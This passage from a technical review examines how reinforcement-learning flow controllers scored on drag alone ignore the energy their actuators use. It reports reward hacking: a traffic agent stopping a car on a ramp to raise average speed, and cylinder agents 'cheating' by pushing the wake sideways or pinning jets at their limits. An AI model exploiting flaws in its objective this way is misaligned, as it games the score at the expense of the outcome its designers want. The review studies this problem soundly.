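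The sudden changes make such losses hard to foresee. In one traffic task, the program controlled a car joining a highway and earned reward for the average speed of all the cars. Programs with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Programs with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, a problem that tests of only the small networks would not have revealed.

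One of the harmless results also depends on how long training ran. In the Atari game whose reward penalized jerky movement too little, larger networks did no harm. But when Pan and colleagues trained on that reward for longer, the true objective rose and then fell.

They also measured how closely each flawed reward correlated with the true objective. Reward hacking did not occur when the two were highly correlated, and it was most common when they were negatively correlated. Between these extremes, it could occur even when the correlation was clearly positive. The correlation was also weaker for trained controllers than for controllers at the start of training, so data from early controllers can make an incomplete score look safer than it is.

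### What later theory adds

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same rise and fall in 30,400 runs on small artificial worlds, using randomly generated pairs of proxy and true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the runs. Designers do not choose rewards at random, so this figure is weak evidence of how often real projects go wrong, but it does show that the pattern appears in a wide range of settings even when nobody designs the rewards to produce it.

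Their explanation also pictures policies as points, which together fill a region with flat walls. An optimiser moves in the direction in which the proxy rises fastest. If this is less than 90 degrees from the direction in which the true reward rises fastest, both rise. When the optimiser reaches a wall, it has to turn and move along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

The robot's path from (6, 6) through (8, 6) to (10, 0) has this shape, with a curved wall and a 45-degree angle. Omitting a more valuable resource would make the angle larger.

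A designer who can put an upper limit on the angle can use it to decide when to stop training. Karwowski and colleagues stop when the score gained per unit of movement drops below a threshold set by that limit. In the two-attribute example, a limit of 45 degrees gives a threshold of 0.71. The robot gains one unit of p per unit of distance on the way to (8, 6) and at most 0.6 along the curve, so the rule stops it at (8, 6), where true utility is 14. The rule prevented the fall in all of their experiments, but by stopping early it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the omitted cost is larger than the designer assumed, the rule is no longer guaranteed to prevent the fall.

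Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true reward improves if training uses a particular penalty for departing from a base policy, which compares how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. The guarantee is empty if the base policy never acts, because any policy that takes an action the base policy never takes is infinitely far from it by this measure.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a much darker conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study fixed rewards that depend only on outcomes, and give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent will bring about a catastrophe unless the designer supplies a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, simple or random behavior is safe. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount can leave people better off than before.

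The result applies poorly to wasted energy. The main proof treats each outcome's value as unrelated to the value of any other, whereas the error from an omitted energy cost is a single term that engineers can often write down. Wasting energy also takes no special competence; for example, a valve stuck open wastes energy. The paper describes most recorded cases of reward hacking as benign and notes that designers can typically fix them by changing the reward.

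### Conditions under which the omission does no harm

Omitting a cost is harmless if that cost never varies, like the standby power of a control computer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this for a robot that cannot affect the attributes its proxy leaves out. If the proxy is the true utility with those attributes fixed at their starting values, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. For example, a controller that only opens and closes dampers can ignore the power used by a ventilation fan that always runs at one speed, as long as the dampers do not change the load on the motor. If someone later installs a variable-speed fan and connects it to the controller, the old score becomes incomplete.

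The omission also matters little if the best controller hardly needs to act after an initial effort. Some learned controllers that stabilise the wake behind a body come close to this. They spend energy to calm the flow, after which the sensors detect little disturbance and the actuators have little to correct. The initial energy becomes negligible compared with a saving that continues for hours. If gusts or turbulence keep disturbing the flow, however, the controller has to keep spending energy.

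Running costs behave very differently. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a three-state example. To reach a large prize, an agent has to pass through an intermediate state that costs 1 per step, and after collecting the prize it waits a long time before it can try again. Suppose the prize is worth 20, the wait lasts about 100 steps, and the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 instead of −1. Under the faulty reward, repeating the whole cycle earns about 0.2 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1. The agent therefore stays there permanently and actually loses 1 per step, the worst possible result in this example. The error is only 2, but it outweighs the prize of 20 because the agent can collect it at every step.

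Another term in the reward can stand in for the missing cost, as commute time may have done for acceleration. The substitute has to rise with the true cost across the controllers that training reaches. The result of Skalse and colleagues implies that no substitute can work perfectly over all policies unless the score ranks them exactly as the true objective does. An imperfect substitute may still be good enough. In the scalar example, weighting effort at a third of its true value does no worse than the baseline. Since Pan and colleagues found that correlations weaken during training, engineers should compare the substitute with measured power on the trained controller, not just on an early one.

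Finally, the actuators' maximum power can limit the loss. If a controller scores at least as well as no control, the pump draws at most P₀, its power with the controller off, so the whole plant draws at most P₀ plus the actuators' maximum power. If P₀ is 1000 W and the actuators can draw at most 30 W, the controller can't raise the total by more than 3%. With actuators rated at 350 W, the limit is 35%, which is too loose to be of much use.

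## Can drag fall while total power rises?

Drag can fall while total power rises. In channel flow, a well-studied system in which fluid moves between two flat, parallel walls, this must happen once drag drops far enough. A pump supplies the pressure that drives the fluid forward, and friction at the walls, the drag, holds it back. When the flow is steady on average, the two forces balance, so the pump's power equals the drag multiplied by the fluid's average speed.

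### Laminar and turbulent flow

At low speeds the flow is laminar, meaning the fluid moves in smooth parallel layers. It is stationary at the walls and fastest in the middle, and its speed across the channel follows a parabola. At higher speeds the flow usually becomes turbulent, and eddies mix the layers. The eddies carry fast fluid close to the walls, so the speed changes more steeply there and friction rises. Engineers judge which kind of flow to expect from the Reynolds number, which increases with the fluid's speed and the channel's size and decreases with viscosity.

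In *Laminar and turbulent comparisons for channel flow and flow control*, Marusic, Joseph and Mahesh (2007) calculated that, at a Reynolds number typical of practical uses, a laminar flow would carry over 1000 times as much fluid as a turbulent one under the same pressure. They recall that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov used to open his turbulence course by asking students how fast the Volga would flow if it became laminar. The answer is hundreds of kilometres per second at the surface.

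Calming a turbulent flow could therefore save a lot of pump power. One way to do this, called transpiration, is to blow fluid in through small holes in the channel walls at some places and suck an equal amount out at others.

### Drag below the laminar level

In 2000 Thomas Bewley conjectured that no transpiration (blowing and suction through the wall) could keep drag below that of a laminar flow with the same flow rate. In some simulations, drag had fallen below that level, but only briefly.

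In 2006 Min, Kang, Speyer and Kim refuted the conjecture with a simulation. The walls blew and sucked fluid in a wave pattern that travelled upstream, and the drag fell below the laminar level and stayed there. The pattern was fixed in advance, so it needed no sensors. *Sublaminar skin-friction drag in controlled channel flow*, a conference abstract on the same work by Kang, Min and colleagues, attributes the result to a reversal of the Reynolds shear stress, the average rate at which velocity fluctuations carry forward momentum across the channel. This stress normally moves momentum towards the walls and adds to friction. Waves that travel downstream have the opposite effect and raise the drag.

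Marusic and colleagues then worked out what any transpiration must do to bring drag below the laminar level. Blowing steadily through one wall and sucking through the other can never do it, and a varying pattern can only if a quantity tied to the power of the blowing exceeds the sum of two terms that are never negative. To meet this condition, a regular wave must blow where the wall pressure is high and suck where it is low, so the actuators work against the pressure in both places. An upstream wave suits this well because its jets meet the oncoming fluid at a higher relative speed, which builds up more pressure on their leading edges.

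Drag can fall below the laminar level only if the walls put power into the fluid. Marusic and colleagues warned that the total power might not fall below the laminar value even when the drag does.

### A pump in the walls

Hoepffner and Fukagata (2009) computed what the waves do when no pressure drives the flow. The fluid still moved along the channel, so they described the waves as pumping. Moarref and Jovanović (2010) explain in *Controlling the onset of turbulence by streamwise traveling waves. Part 1* that the fluid moves in the opposite direction to the wave, which is why an upstream wave helps the flow along. The walls now do part of the pump's work, and Hoepffner and Fukagata found that driving a given flow this way takes more power than driving it with pressure. A score that counts only drag rewards the controller for reducing the pump's work but leaves out the work the walls do instead.

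In one calculation from *Controlling the onset of turbulence by streamwise traveling waves. Part 2*, by Lieu, Moarref and Jovanović (2010), an upstream wave blows at up to a quarter of the fluid's speed in the middle of the channel. They hold the pressure constant, so the lower drag appears as a 52% increase in flow.

If the pump draws 100 units of power before control, it draws 152 with the wave on, because it moves 52% more fluid against the same pressure. The walls draw another 145. An uncontrolled laminar flow would need 52% more pressure to reach the same flow rate, so its pump would draw 1.52 × 152, or 231 units.

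| At the same, higher flow rate | Laminar, no control | Upstream wave |
|---|---|---|
| Pump power | 231 | 152 |
| Actuation power | 0 | 145 |
| Total | 231 | 297 |

Measured against the laminar flow, the raw saving is 34%, the net energy saving is minus 29% and the gain is 0.54.

That calculation leaves out turbulence, which makes the energy balance worse. Lieu and colleagues also ran three-dimensional simulations with small random disturbances, too weak to make the uncontrolled flow turbulent. The upstream wave amplified them until the flow became turbulent. The extra flow shrank from 52% to 12%, while the walls still drew 108 units of power. Drag was still slightly below the laminar level, but total power was roughly three quarters higher than a laminar flow would have needed.

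### Why the walls always use more than the pump saves

In 2009 Bewley, and independently Fukagata, Sugiyama and Kasagi, proved that for any pattern of blowing and suction, the actuation power is at least as large as the pump power saved by going below the laminar drag. Floryan (2022), in *A fundamental limit on energy savings in controlled channel flow*, derives this from the energy balance in a form that also covers channels with moving walls. The argument is simplest when the walls are stationary.

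Let u be the velocity of the fluid and μ its viscosity. The gradient ∇u measures how quickly the velocity changes from one point to the next. Friction inside the fluid turns motion into heat at a rate μ‖∇u‖², where ‖∇u‖² is the squared gradient added up over the whole channel. The fluid cannot store ever more energy of motion, so over a long time the power that goes in must equal the heat that comes out:

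P + A = μ⟨‖∇u‖²⟩.

P is the pump power, A is the actuation power, and the angle brackets denote a time average. A includes both the work of blowing and sucking against the pressure and the kinetic energy that the jets add.

Now compare this flow with the uncontrolled laminar flow u_L that has the same flow rate. Write u = u_L + u′, so that u′ is the departure from laminar flow. Squaring the gradient gives

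‖∇u‖² = ‖∇u_L‖² + ‖∇u′‖² + 2∫∇u_L : ∇u′ dV,

where the last term multiplies the two gradients together, component by component, and adds up the products.

That last term is zero. Integration by parts splits it into an interior piece and a wall piece. The laminar profile is a parabola, so its curvature is constant, and the interior piece is that curvature times the integral of the streamwise component of u′. This integral is zero because both flows have the same flow rate. The wall piece contains only the streamwise component of u′, which is zero at the walls because the jets blow perpendicular to them.

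The laminar flow has no actuation power, so its pump power is P_L = μ‖∇u_L‖². Subtracting this from the balance leaves

P + A − P_L = μ⟨‖∇u′‖²⟩.

The right-hand side is a viscosity times a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. The total power therefore never drops below the laminar value, and any departure from laminar flow raises it.

Rearranged, the equation shows where the actuation power goes:

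A = (P_L − P) + μ⟨‖∇u′‖²⟩.

The actuators supply enough power to replace all the pump power saved and to account for the extra heat from the disturbance they cause. In the table above, the 145 units of actuation power equal the 79 units saved at the pump plus 66 units of extra heat.

Drag alone doesn't show whether a controller spends more power than it saves. In the calculations of Lieu and colleagues without turbulence, a stronger upstream wave lowered the drag every time. Three waves of increasing strength raised the flow by 3%, 17% and 52%. But the net result, which they define as the extra flow minus the actuation power, both as percentages of the uncontrolled values, fell from −3% to −21% to −93%.

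Floryan shows that the same limit holds if one wall slides along the channel and drags the fluid with it, or if the control moves the walls sideways instead of blowing fluid through them. Fukagata and colleagues had already extended the limit to straight ducts of any constant cross-section. The limit does not cover channels whose walls are not flat. *Sub-laminar drag over slip surfaces in turbulent channel flow*, a conference abstract, lists surface grooves and curved flows among the other ways to get below the laminar drag. Grooves use no power, so when they lower drag below the laminar level, they also lower total power.

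### A possible way around the limit

Floryan also found a case that the proof does not cover. If the walls slide sideways and blow and suck at the same time, an extra term appears in the balance, and the total power is below the laminar value when

ρ⟨∫ w² s dA⟩ > μ⟨‖∇u′‖²⟩.

Here ρ is the density of the fluid, w is the sideways speed of the wall, and s is the speed at which fluid leaves through the wall, with negative values where fluid enters. The integral runs over both walls.

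The extra term comes from sideways momentum. Fluid that enters the channel through a sliding patch of wall has to pick up the patch's sideways speed, which takes work. Fluid that leaves through a sliding patch gives up its sideways momentum and helps push the wall along. The two effects cancel if the wall slides equally fast everywhere. The controller gains energy from this exchange only if the wall slides faster, on average, where it sucks fluid out than where it blows fluid in.

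The left side of the criterion depends only on the designer's choices, so it is easy to compute in advance. The right side depends on how the fluid responds, and a pattern that makes the left side large may produce even more extra heat. Floryan knew of no active control that had achieved a net power below the laminar value. The criterion also assumes that the machinery recovers all the power the fluid returns to the walls, but real devices recover only part of it.

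### Savings against turbulent flow

Control can still save energy in practice, because most pipes and channels carry turbulent flow. A turbulent flow without control obeys the same balance with A = 0, so its pump draws exactly μ⟨‖∇u′‖²⟩ more power than the laminar value, where u′ is now the turbulent motion. A controller can save at most this excess, which is nearly all of the pump's power at high Reynolds numbers. In the example of Marusic and colleagues, where laminar flow carries 1000 times as much fluid at the same pressure, the limit would allow a net saving of 99.9%. But it may not be possible to make the flow laminar at such speeds.

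Moarref and Jovanović analysed the case in which a wave keeps laminar a flow that would otherwise become turbulent. The benefit is then fixed at the difference between the laminar and turbulent flow rates, while the power used for blowing grows roughly with the square of the blowing speed. The best wave is therefore the weakest one that still prevents turbulence.

Lieu and colleagues tested this in simulations with a moderate initial disturbance that was strong enough to make the uncontrolled flow turbulent. The drag coefficient in the table is the drag divided by the square of the flow speed, scaled so that the uncontrolled turbulent flow has a value of 100. The laminar flow has a value of 44.

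| Wave direction and peak blowing speed (share of mid-channel speed) | Drag coefficient | Extra flow | Actuation power | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Downstream, 7% | 48 | 52% | 26% | 26% |
| Downstream, 10% | 51 | 47% | 50% | −3% |
| Upstream, 3% | 85 | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Upstream, 10% | 65 | 31% | 42% | −11% |
| Upstream, 25% | 38 | 77% | 156% | −79% |

The strongest upstream wave has the lowest drag of the five and is the only one below the laminar level, but it also has by far the largest net loss. The weaker downstream wave ranks second on drag and first on net power. On its own it raises drag above the laminar level, and its benefit comes from preventing turbulence.

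The result also depends on the no-control baseline. The downstream wave that blows at 10% has a net loss of 39% if the uncontrolled flow would have stayed laminar, and 3% if a moderate disturbance would have made it turbulent. With a large disturbance, the wave fails to prevent turbulence and its net loss is 51%. Lieu and colleagues ran these simulations at a very low Reynolds number, so the percentages may not apply to industrial pipes.

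Walls that slide from side to side disrupt the eddies near them, but they also drag the adjacent fluid along, which takes power. Lieu and colleagues report the results of Quadrio and Ricco, who simulated 37 combinations of control settings in 2004. The largest drag reduction was 44.7% and the largest net power saving was 7.3%. These figures may come from different settings, but since no setting had a net saving above 7.3%, the one with the largest drag reduction must have used at least 37.4% of the uncontrolled pumping power to move the walls. It therefore saved at most 1.2 units of pumping power for each unit used to move them. Frohnapfel and colleagues note that some settings reduced drag a great deal and still lost energy overall.

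Yao, Chen and Hussain (2021), in *Composite active drag control in turbulent channel flows*, report a much better balance from combining two low-power methods in a simulation. In opposition control, the controller measures fluid moving towards or away from the wall a short distance above it, and the wall blows or sucks to counter that motion. The other method uses a weak force to push fluid sideways near the wall, creating large, slow swirls. Alone, the methods reduced drag by 23% and 19% respectively. Together, at the best settings, they reduced it by 32.5% and used power equal to only about 1% of the pump's, for a net saving of 31.5%.

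Based on the simulation's Reynolds numbers, a fully laminar flow would need about 26% of the uncontrolled pump power, so net saving can be at most about 74%. The composite control's 31.5% is a little over two fifths of that limit.

Yao and colleagues caution that their 1% figure excludes losses in the actuators. If only a tenth of the electricity reached the fluid, the actuators would draw 10% of the pump power and the net saving would still be about 22%. The saving would disappear only if efficiency fell to around 3%. The bigger doubts are whether anyone can build the devices and whether the method works at higher Reynolds numbers. The simulated controller uses the fluid's velocity at points above the wall, where a real sensor would disturb the flow. Methods that act on the eddies near the wall also tend to become less effective as the Reynolds number rises, although Yao and colleagues hope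 that the large swirls will make up for this.

### Energy against time

All the net savings so far depend on how much fluid the pump delivers and how fast. Frohnapfel and colleagues show this by plotting each flow as a point. The vertical axis is the energy used to deliver a given volume of fluid, and the horizontal axis is one divided by the average speed, which is the time the fluid takes to travel a given distance. Points closer to the bottom left are better.

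Without control, the energy needed to pump a unit of volume grows roughly as the speed to the power 7/4 in turbulent flow and in proportion to the speed in laminar flow, so an operator can always save energy by pumping more slowly. Running a turbulent flow 10% slower cuts the energy per litre by about 17% without any actuators. A slowdown of just over 4% saves 7.3%, as much as the best of the oscillating walls. A controller rewarded only for low energy per litre could therefore earn a good score by delivering the fluid late, because the score leaves out time.

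The direction in which a friction-reducing control moves the point depends on what the operator keeps constant. At constant flow rate, the point moves straight down, because the same fluid arrives in the same time for less energy. At constant pressure, it moves left, because the fluid arrives sooner and the pump spends the same energy on each litre. At constant pump power, it moves diagonally towards the origin. Adding the actuation energy then lifts the point in every case. The points for some of the oscillating walls start below the turbulent curve and end up above it. The point for the travelling wave of Min and colleagues starts below the laminar curve, and the actuation energy lifts it back above, as the theorem requires.

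The best direction depends on what the operator needs. Frohnapfel and colleagues represent this with a cost function of energy and time, and set a maximum for each. Without these limits, minimising energy alone would stop the pump, and minimising time alone would lead to unlimited energy use. For an operator who cares equally about both, their example adds the squares of the two.

The weaker downstream wave shows how much the choice matters. Lieu and colleagues held the pressure constant and reported a net gain of 26%. But the pump drew 52% more power because it moved 52% more fluid, and the control at the walls used another 26% of the original power, so total power rose by 78%. Each litre took about 17% more energy and arrived in about two thirds of the time. By the 7/4 rule, an uncontrolled turbulent flow at that higher speed would have used about twice the original energy per litre, so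 the wave saves energy if an operator needs the faster flow but only raises the electricity bill otherwise.

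## What do learning agents do when scored on drag alone?

The travelling waves and sliding walls in the last section follow patterns that researchers fixed in advance. Since 2019, researchers have also used reinforcement learning programs, called agents, to search for patterns, mostly in simulations and usually with a score based on drag. The limit on total power in a channel applies to learned blowing as much as to hand-designed waves, so it matters how much of the raw saving an agent's control uses up.

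### The cylinder and its lift penalty

A cylinder in a slow stream sheds vortices alternately from its top and underside, and this wake adds to the drag. In 2019 Jean Rabault and colleagues simulated this flow in two dimensions, with two small jets at the cylinder's top and bottom. Whenever one jet blows, the other sucks in the same amount of fluid. An agent read 151 probes in the flow, set the strength of the jets, and learned to cut the drag by 8%. Jia and Xu (2024), in *Energy-efficient flow control via optimized synthetic jet placement using deep reinforcement learning*, credit this work as the first to control a flow with a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning.

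The 8% drag reduction was close to the most that calming the wake could achieve, because some drag would remain even if the wake were perfectly steady. Paris, Beneddine and Dandois (2020), in *Robust flow control and optimal sensor placement using deep reinforcement learning*, calculate that the 8% amounts to 93% of the drag caused by vortex shedding.

The score was the drag reduction minus a penalty on the lift, or sideways force, which is the first of the two rewards that Xia and colleagues later compared. The penalty was added because an agent can also reduce drag by pushing the wake to one side. In *Toward Fully Stabilized Flow Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jia and Xu (2026) call it "cheating" when an agent earns a higher reward by sacrificing the stability of the lift, and they trace the discussion of it to Rabault and his co-authors. So researchers knew early on that agents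 could exploit a score based on drag alone, and they penalized the exploit they had noticed, but the score still left out the energy that the jets use.

### Friction as the whole score

Sonoda, Liu and colleagues later studied fully developed turbulence in a channel, and believed they were the first to apply reinforcement learning to it (*Reinforcement Learning of Control Strategies for Reducing Skin Friction Drag*, 2022). In their simulation, the agent can blow or suck fluid through the wall at every grid point, at up to about 6% of the flow's mean speed. It receives the fluid's velocity a short distance above each point. Its basic reward is the negative of the friction coefficient.

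Four trained versions of the agent, with slightly different networks, reduced friction by 27% to 35% in a full-sized channel, against 23% for opposition control. The learned controllers mostly blow or suck at full permitted strength and switch abruptly between the two, which resembles the bang-bang control that tends to result when effort is not penalized. With one of them, the wall alternated between blowing and suction as fast as the simulation allowed its commands to update.

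Sonoda and colleagues then wrote simplified rules by hand to find out which features mattered. In one family, the wall responds to the fluid's speed along the channel, and a single number sets how steeply. A gentle response cut friction by 6%, steeper ones by 20% and 32%, and a rule that jumps from full suction to full blowing by 37%. The rule with the best friction score in this family therefore runs every point of the wall at full strength all the time. But when the wall responds only to motion towards and away from it, as in opposition control, steeper rules did worse, and the most abrupt one cut friction by only 9%.

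None of these savings subtract the energy the agents use. Four years later, Tonti and Vinuesa calculated how much energy such an agent uses. They simulated a similar channel with one agent at each grid point, all following the same policy. They trained the agents in a small box of fluid with 256 grid points on the wall, then tested them in a larger one on 50 starting flows the agents had not seen. The flow rate is constant, so a given percentage cut in drag cuts pump power by the same percentage. The agents' power use is given below as a share of the uncontrolled pump power, and the gains are calculated from it.

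| Reward during training | Drag reduction | Actuation power | Net energy saving | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall friction | 31.9% | 5.90% | 26.1% | 5.4 |
| Low attribution (flow velocity) | 33.2% | 3.02% | 30.2% | 11 |
| Low attribution (friction) | 34.1% | 2.76% | 31.4% | 12 |
| Low attribution (friction and wall pressure) | 34.4% | 0.43% | 34.0% | 80 |
| None (opposition control) | 23.1% | 0.15% | 22.9% | about 150 |

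The agent trained on friction beats opposition control by 8.9 points on drag, but by only 3.2 points after subtracting actuation power. It uses 5.75 points more actuation power than opposition control, so each extra unit of power saves only about 1.5 units. The table's figures are for perfect actuators, and the lead disappears if less than about 65% of the electricity the actuators draw reaches the fluid.

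The friction agent still achieves a large net saving over no control, but it misses further savings because its score omits actuation energy. The last learned controller in the table saves 8 points more, and nearly 70% of that difference comes from lower actuation power. Tonti and Vinuesa report a spread of about 2 points between starting flows for each net saving. That spread doesn't cover variation between training runs, so the net saving of another friction agent might be closer to that of opposition control or further from it.

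The kinetic energy of the jets accounts for at most 0.14% of the pump power under any of these controllers. Pressure work, done by blowing and sucking against the wall pressure, makes up 98% of the power the friction agent uses. Tonti and Vinuesa count power only where the wall does work on the fluid, and do not subtract the work the fluid does on the wall elsewhere.

The friction agent blows and sucks in long patches, close to the permitted limit, regardless of the local pressure. Its commands also change quickly, staying similar for only one or two viscous time units (the natural time scale of the flow near the wall), while the eddies it targets last for 10 to 30.

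### Saving energy without an energy term

The best agent in the table also had no energy term in its reward. The reward comes from explainable deep learning, a set of methods for finding which inputs a neural network relies on. One of these methods, SHAP, gives each input a positive or negative share of the network's prediction, called an attribution.

Tonti and Vinuesa first train a network to predict a quantity, such as the friction coefficient, a moment ahead from the fluid's velocity. SHAP then gives every point in the flow an attribution, which is large where the local motion strongly affects the prediction. This calculation is too slow to repeat at every control step, so they train a second network to estimate the attributions directly. The agent's reward is the negative of the attributions' average size over the whole flow. The agent therefore does best when no region strongly affects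 the predicted quantity, which in practice means weakening the eddies near the wall.

The three agents of this kind differ only in the quantity that the first network predicts. The agent whose network predicts future velocity spends 3.02% of the pump power, and the one whose network predicts friction spends 2.76%. For the third agent, Tonti and Vinuesa averaged the weights of the friction network and a network that predicts fluctuations in wall pressure. That agent spends 0.43%.

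The agent uses so little energy because it acts mostly where the wall pressure is close to zero, so its jets have little to push against. Tonti and Vinuesa call this "pressure-gated actuation". The jets are also weaker, and their commands stay similar for about five viscous time units, close to the four under opposition control. The reward had no term for any of these behaviors.

Nearly all the energy spent on control is pressure multiplied by wall velocity, and the agent that spends little is the only one whose reward contains information about wall pressure. Pressure seems to substitute for the missing energy term, much as commute time may have substituted for hard acceleration in the traffic simulator of Pan and colleagues. This explanation is imperfect, because the pressure fluctuations were about as large under this agent as under the others, although the link between pressure and blowing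 changed. Tonti and Vinuesa offer their account as an interpretation and did not test it by, for example, training an agent on wall pressure alone.

Energy use also came back in when the researchers chose which agent to report. Tonti and Vinuesa took a weighted average of the two networks, trying weights from 0.70 to 0.95 on the friction network. The net saving ranged from 32.1% to 34.0%, and they report the agent with the highest, which had a weight of 0.8. That agent also had the highest drag reduction, so a choice on drag alone would have picked it too. The selection overstates the net saving by two percentage points at most, and even the lowest figure in the range is above the net saving of every other controller in the table.

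The four learned controllers differ by 2.5 points on drag but by 8 points on net saving, so even a well-designed drag reward does not remove the need to account for energy.

### Equal drag, unequal jets

Jia and Xu show how little one can infer about a cylinder's jets from its drag. They simulated a cylinder between two walls at Reynolds numbers from 100 to 400 and trained agents with the jets in five positions. The basic reward was again drag reduction minus a multiple of the lift, with no energy term. In the table, the angle is measured from the rearmost point of the cylinder, and the jet flow is relative to the oncoming stream.

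| Reynolds number | Jet position | Drag reduction | Mean jet flow | Standard deviation of jet flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60° | 20% | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 200 | 90° | 20% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 300 | 75° | 31% | 0.00 | 1.11 |
| 300 | 90° | 28% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 400 | 75° | 37% | 0.02 | 1.18 |
| 400 | 105° | 33% | 0.06 | 0.17 |

At a Reynolds number of 200, the agents with jets at 60° and at 90° both cut the drag by 20%, but one uses a mean jet flow of 31% and the other 1%. A score based on drag alone would rate them equally.

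The kinetic part of a jet's power grows with the cube of its speed, so a controller that uses 31 times the flow of another can use far more than 31 times the power. Jia and Xu report no power, but a rough estimate is possible if the 31% is a share of the fluid that would pass through an opening as wide as the cylinder. Each jet's slot spans 10° of the surface, which is less than a tenth of the diameter, so the fluid would have to leave at about 3.5 times the speed of the stream. Its kinetic energy alone would then take several times the power that the lower drag saves, while the agent at 90° would need almost no power. If the estimate is even roughly right, the two controllers score the same on drag, but one loses energy overall and the other saves it.

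Another reason the mean flow is a poor measure of effort is that it counts blowing as positive and suction as negative, so a jet that alternates strongly between the two can average zero. This happened with the jets at 75° and a Reynolds number of 300, where the mean flow is 0.00 but the standard deviation is 1.11, about 37 times that of the jets at 90°. Jia and Xu leave the energy column blank for this case. At Reynolds numbers of both 300 and 400, the jets also fluctuate widely at the position with the greatest drag reduction, which is the position a designer would choose based on drag.

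Another of Jia and Xu's agents, with the jets at 105° and a Reynolds number of 400, found what they call a "shortcut". They had kept the basic reward but changed some settings of the learning algorithm to make training steadier. The reward rose smoothly and leveled off, so the training curve gave no sign of a problem, but the resulting controller held the jets at the limit of their range. This cut the drag substantially and drove the lift to its maximum. The reward included a lift penalty meant to prevent this behavior, but the penalty was evidently too small to outweigh the drag reduction.

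Their repair was to add reward terms for fluctuations in drag and lift and to give the agent a history of pressure readings instead of a single snapshot. The jets kept oscillating when only the reward was changed. With both changes, the wake became steady at all four Reynolds numbers, and in most cases the jets settled to weak, smooth action. The best of these controllers cuts drag by 34% at a Reynolds number of 400. That is 3 percentage points less than the wildly swinging jets at 75° achieved, so the more sensible controller would score worse on drag alone. The repaired reward still has no energy term, and the jets weaken because a steady wake needs little control.

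Jia and Xu (2024) varied the position of the jets on round and square cylinders at a Reynolds number of 100, and criticized existing studies for not fully evaluating the energy that control uses. On the square cylinder, jets near the front corners used 27 times as much energy as jets near the rear corners and reduced drag less, by 12% against 14.4%. Ranking the two positions by drag alone would still have put the rear corners first, but it would have left out the much larger difference in energy.

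### When a calm wake makes the omission harmless

Other agents trained with no energy term have used very little energy. Paris and colleagues trained one on flow past a cylinder at a Reynolds number of 120, in a two-dimensional simulation with 12 pressure sensors in the wake. Its reward penalised drag and, with a weight of 0.2, the lift averaged over one cycle of vortex shedding. The agent cut drag by 18.4% and, once the flow had settled, saved about 71 times the power its jets used.

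Each of these flows has a steady wake that satisfies the equations of motion with the jets off. This wake is unstable and isn't seen without control, because small disturbances grow until vortices form. Once a controller has brought the flow close to the steady wake, it needs little energy because it only has to correct small departures.

At the start, the agent's jets draw up to 22% of the drag power of the uncontrolled cylinder, and the total of drag and jet power is briefly higher than with no control. The total falls below the uncontrolled level 13 time steps after control begins, long before the flow has settled. Afterwards the jets draw less than 0.3% on average.

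The margin shrinks as the wake becomes harder to control. Paris and colleagues trained separate agents at other Reynolds numbers. Dividing the drag reduction by the gain gives the jets' power as a fraction of the uncontrolled drag power.

| Reynolds number | Drag reduction | Gain | Jet power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.9% | 173 | 0.1% |
| 120 | 18.4% | 71 | 0.3% |
| 150 | 21.2% | 20 | 1.1% |
| 200 | 28.6% | 9.2 | 3.1% |

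Between Reynolds numbers of 100 and 200, the drag reduction nearly doubles, while the jets' power grows about 36-fold. Paris and colleagues tuned the lift weight only at 120, so better tuning might improve the other rows. All four rows are for two-dimensional laminar flow. Real wakes start to become three-dimensional at a Reynolds number of about 200, and road vehicles operate at numbers thousands of times higher. These results don't show that keeping a wake calm would still take little power under those conditions.

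Paris and colleagues attribute the jets' restraint partly to the lift penalty. They tried weights from 0 to 5, and the gain was highest near 0.2. With a smaller weight, the agent used larger actions. With a much larger one, it explored too little in training to find the strong early actions that calm the wake. The drag reduction hardly changed across the weights they tried, and the gain stayed well above 1 for a wide range of them. So the penalty helped, but the wake itself seems to have been the main reason the jets were restrained.

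Paris and colleagues' comparison with earlier research shows that reducing drag on a cylinder can take more power than it saves. At a Reynolds number of 200, other groups had reduced drag by about a quarter or more by rotating the cylinder back and forth. Two of these controls had gains of 0.07 and 0.26, meaning the motor would have drawn about 14 and 4 times the power it saved. Paris and colleagues caution against close comparison, because power figures for rotation often ignore the cylinder's inertia.

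Xia and colleagues tested directly, on their square block at a Reynolds number of 100, whether an energy term changes what an agent learns. Their net-power reward is

r = ΔP − P_act,

where ΔP is the power saved through lower drag and P_act is the power of the jets:

ΔP = (F₀ − F) U, P_act = ρ |U₁|³ S + ρ |U₂|³ S.

F₀ is the average drag force without control and F is the drag force with it. U is the speed of the oncoming stream, ρ is the fluid density, U₁ and U₂ are the speeds of the two jets, and S is the area of one jet. The other reward is the drag and lift score from the cylinder work.

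Agents trained on either reward removed nearly all the drag that comes from vortex shedding. The formula for P_act suggests that this is because the energy term is close to zero once the wake is calm, which makes the two rewards practically the same. With the jets at full flow, P_act is about 28% of the drag power of the uncontrolled block. At a tenth of that flow, it is a thousand times smaller, about 0.03%.

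The comparison is incomplete because Xia and colleagues plot the drag for each reward but not the power of the jets. The agents trained on drag and lift may have used more energy, particularly in the first seconds. The formula also covers only the jets' kinetic energy. In Tonti and Vinuesa's channel, that was the smallest part of the energy used, and pressure work was nearly all of it. The kinetic part is certainly larger for the jets on the block, which can blow as fast as the oncoming stream and much faster than the channel walls, but a reward that looks complete may still omit a term such as pressure work.

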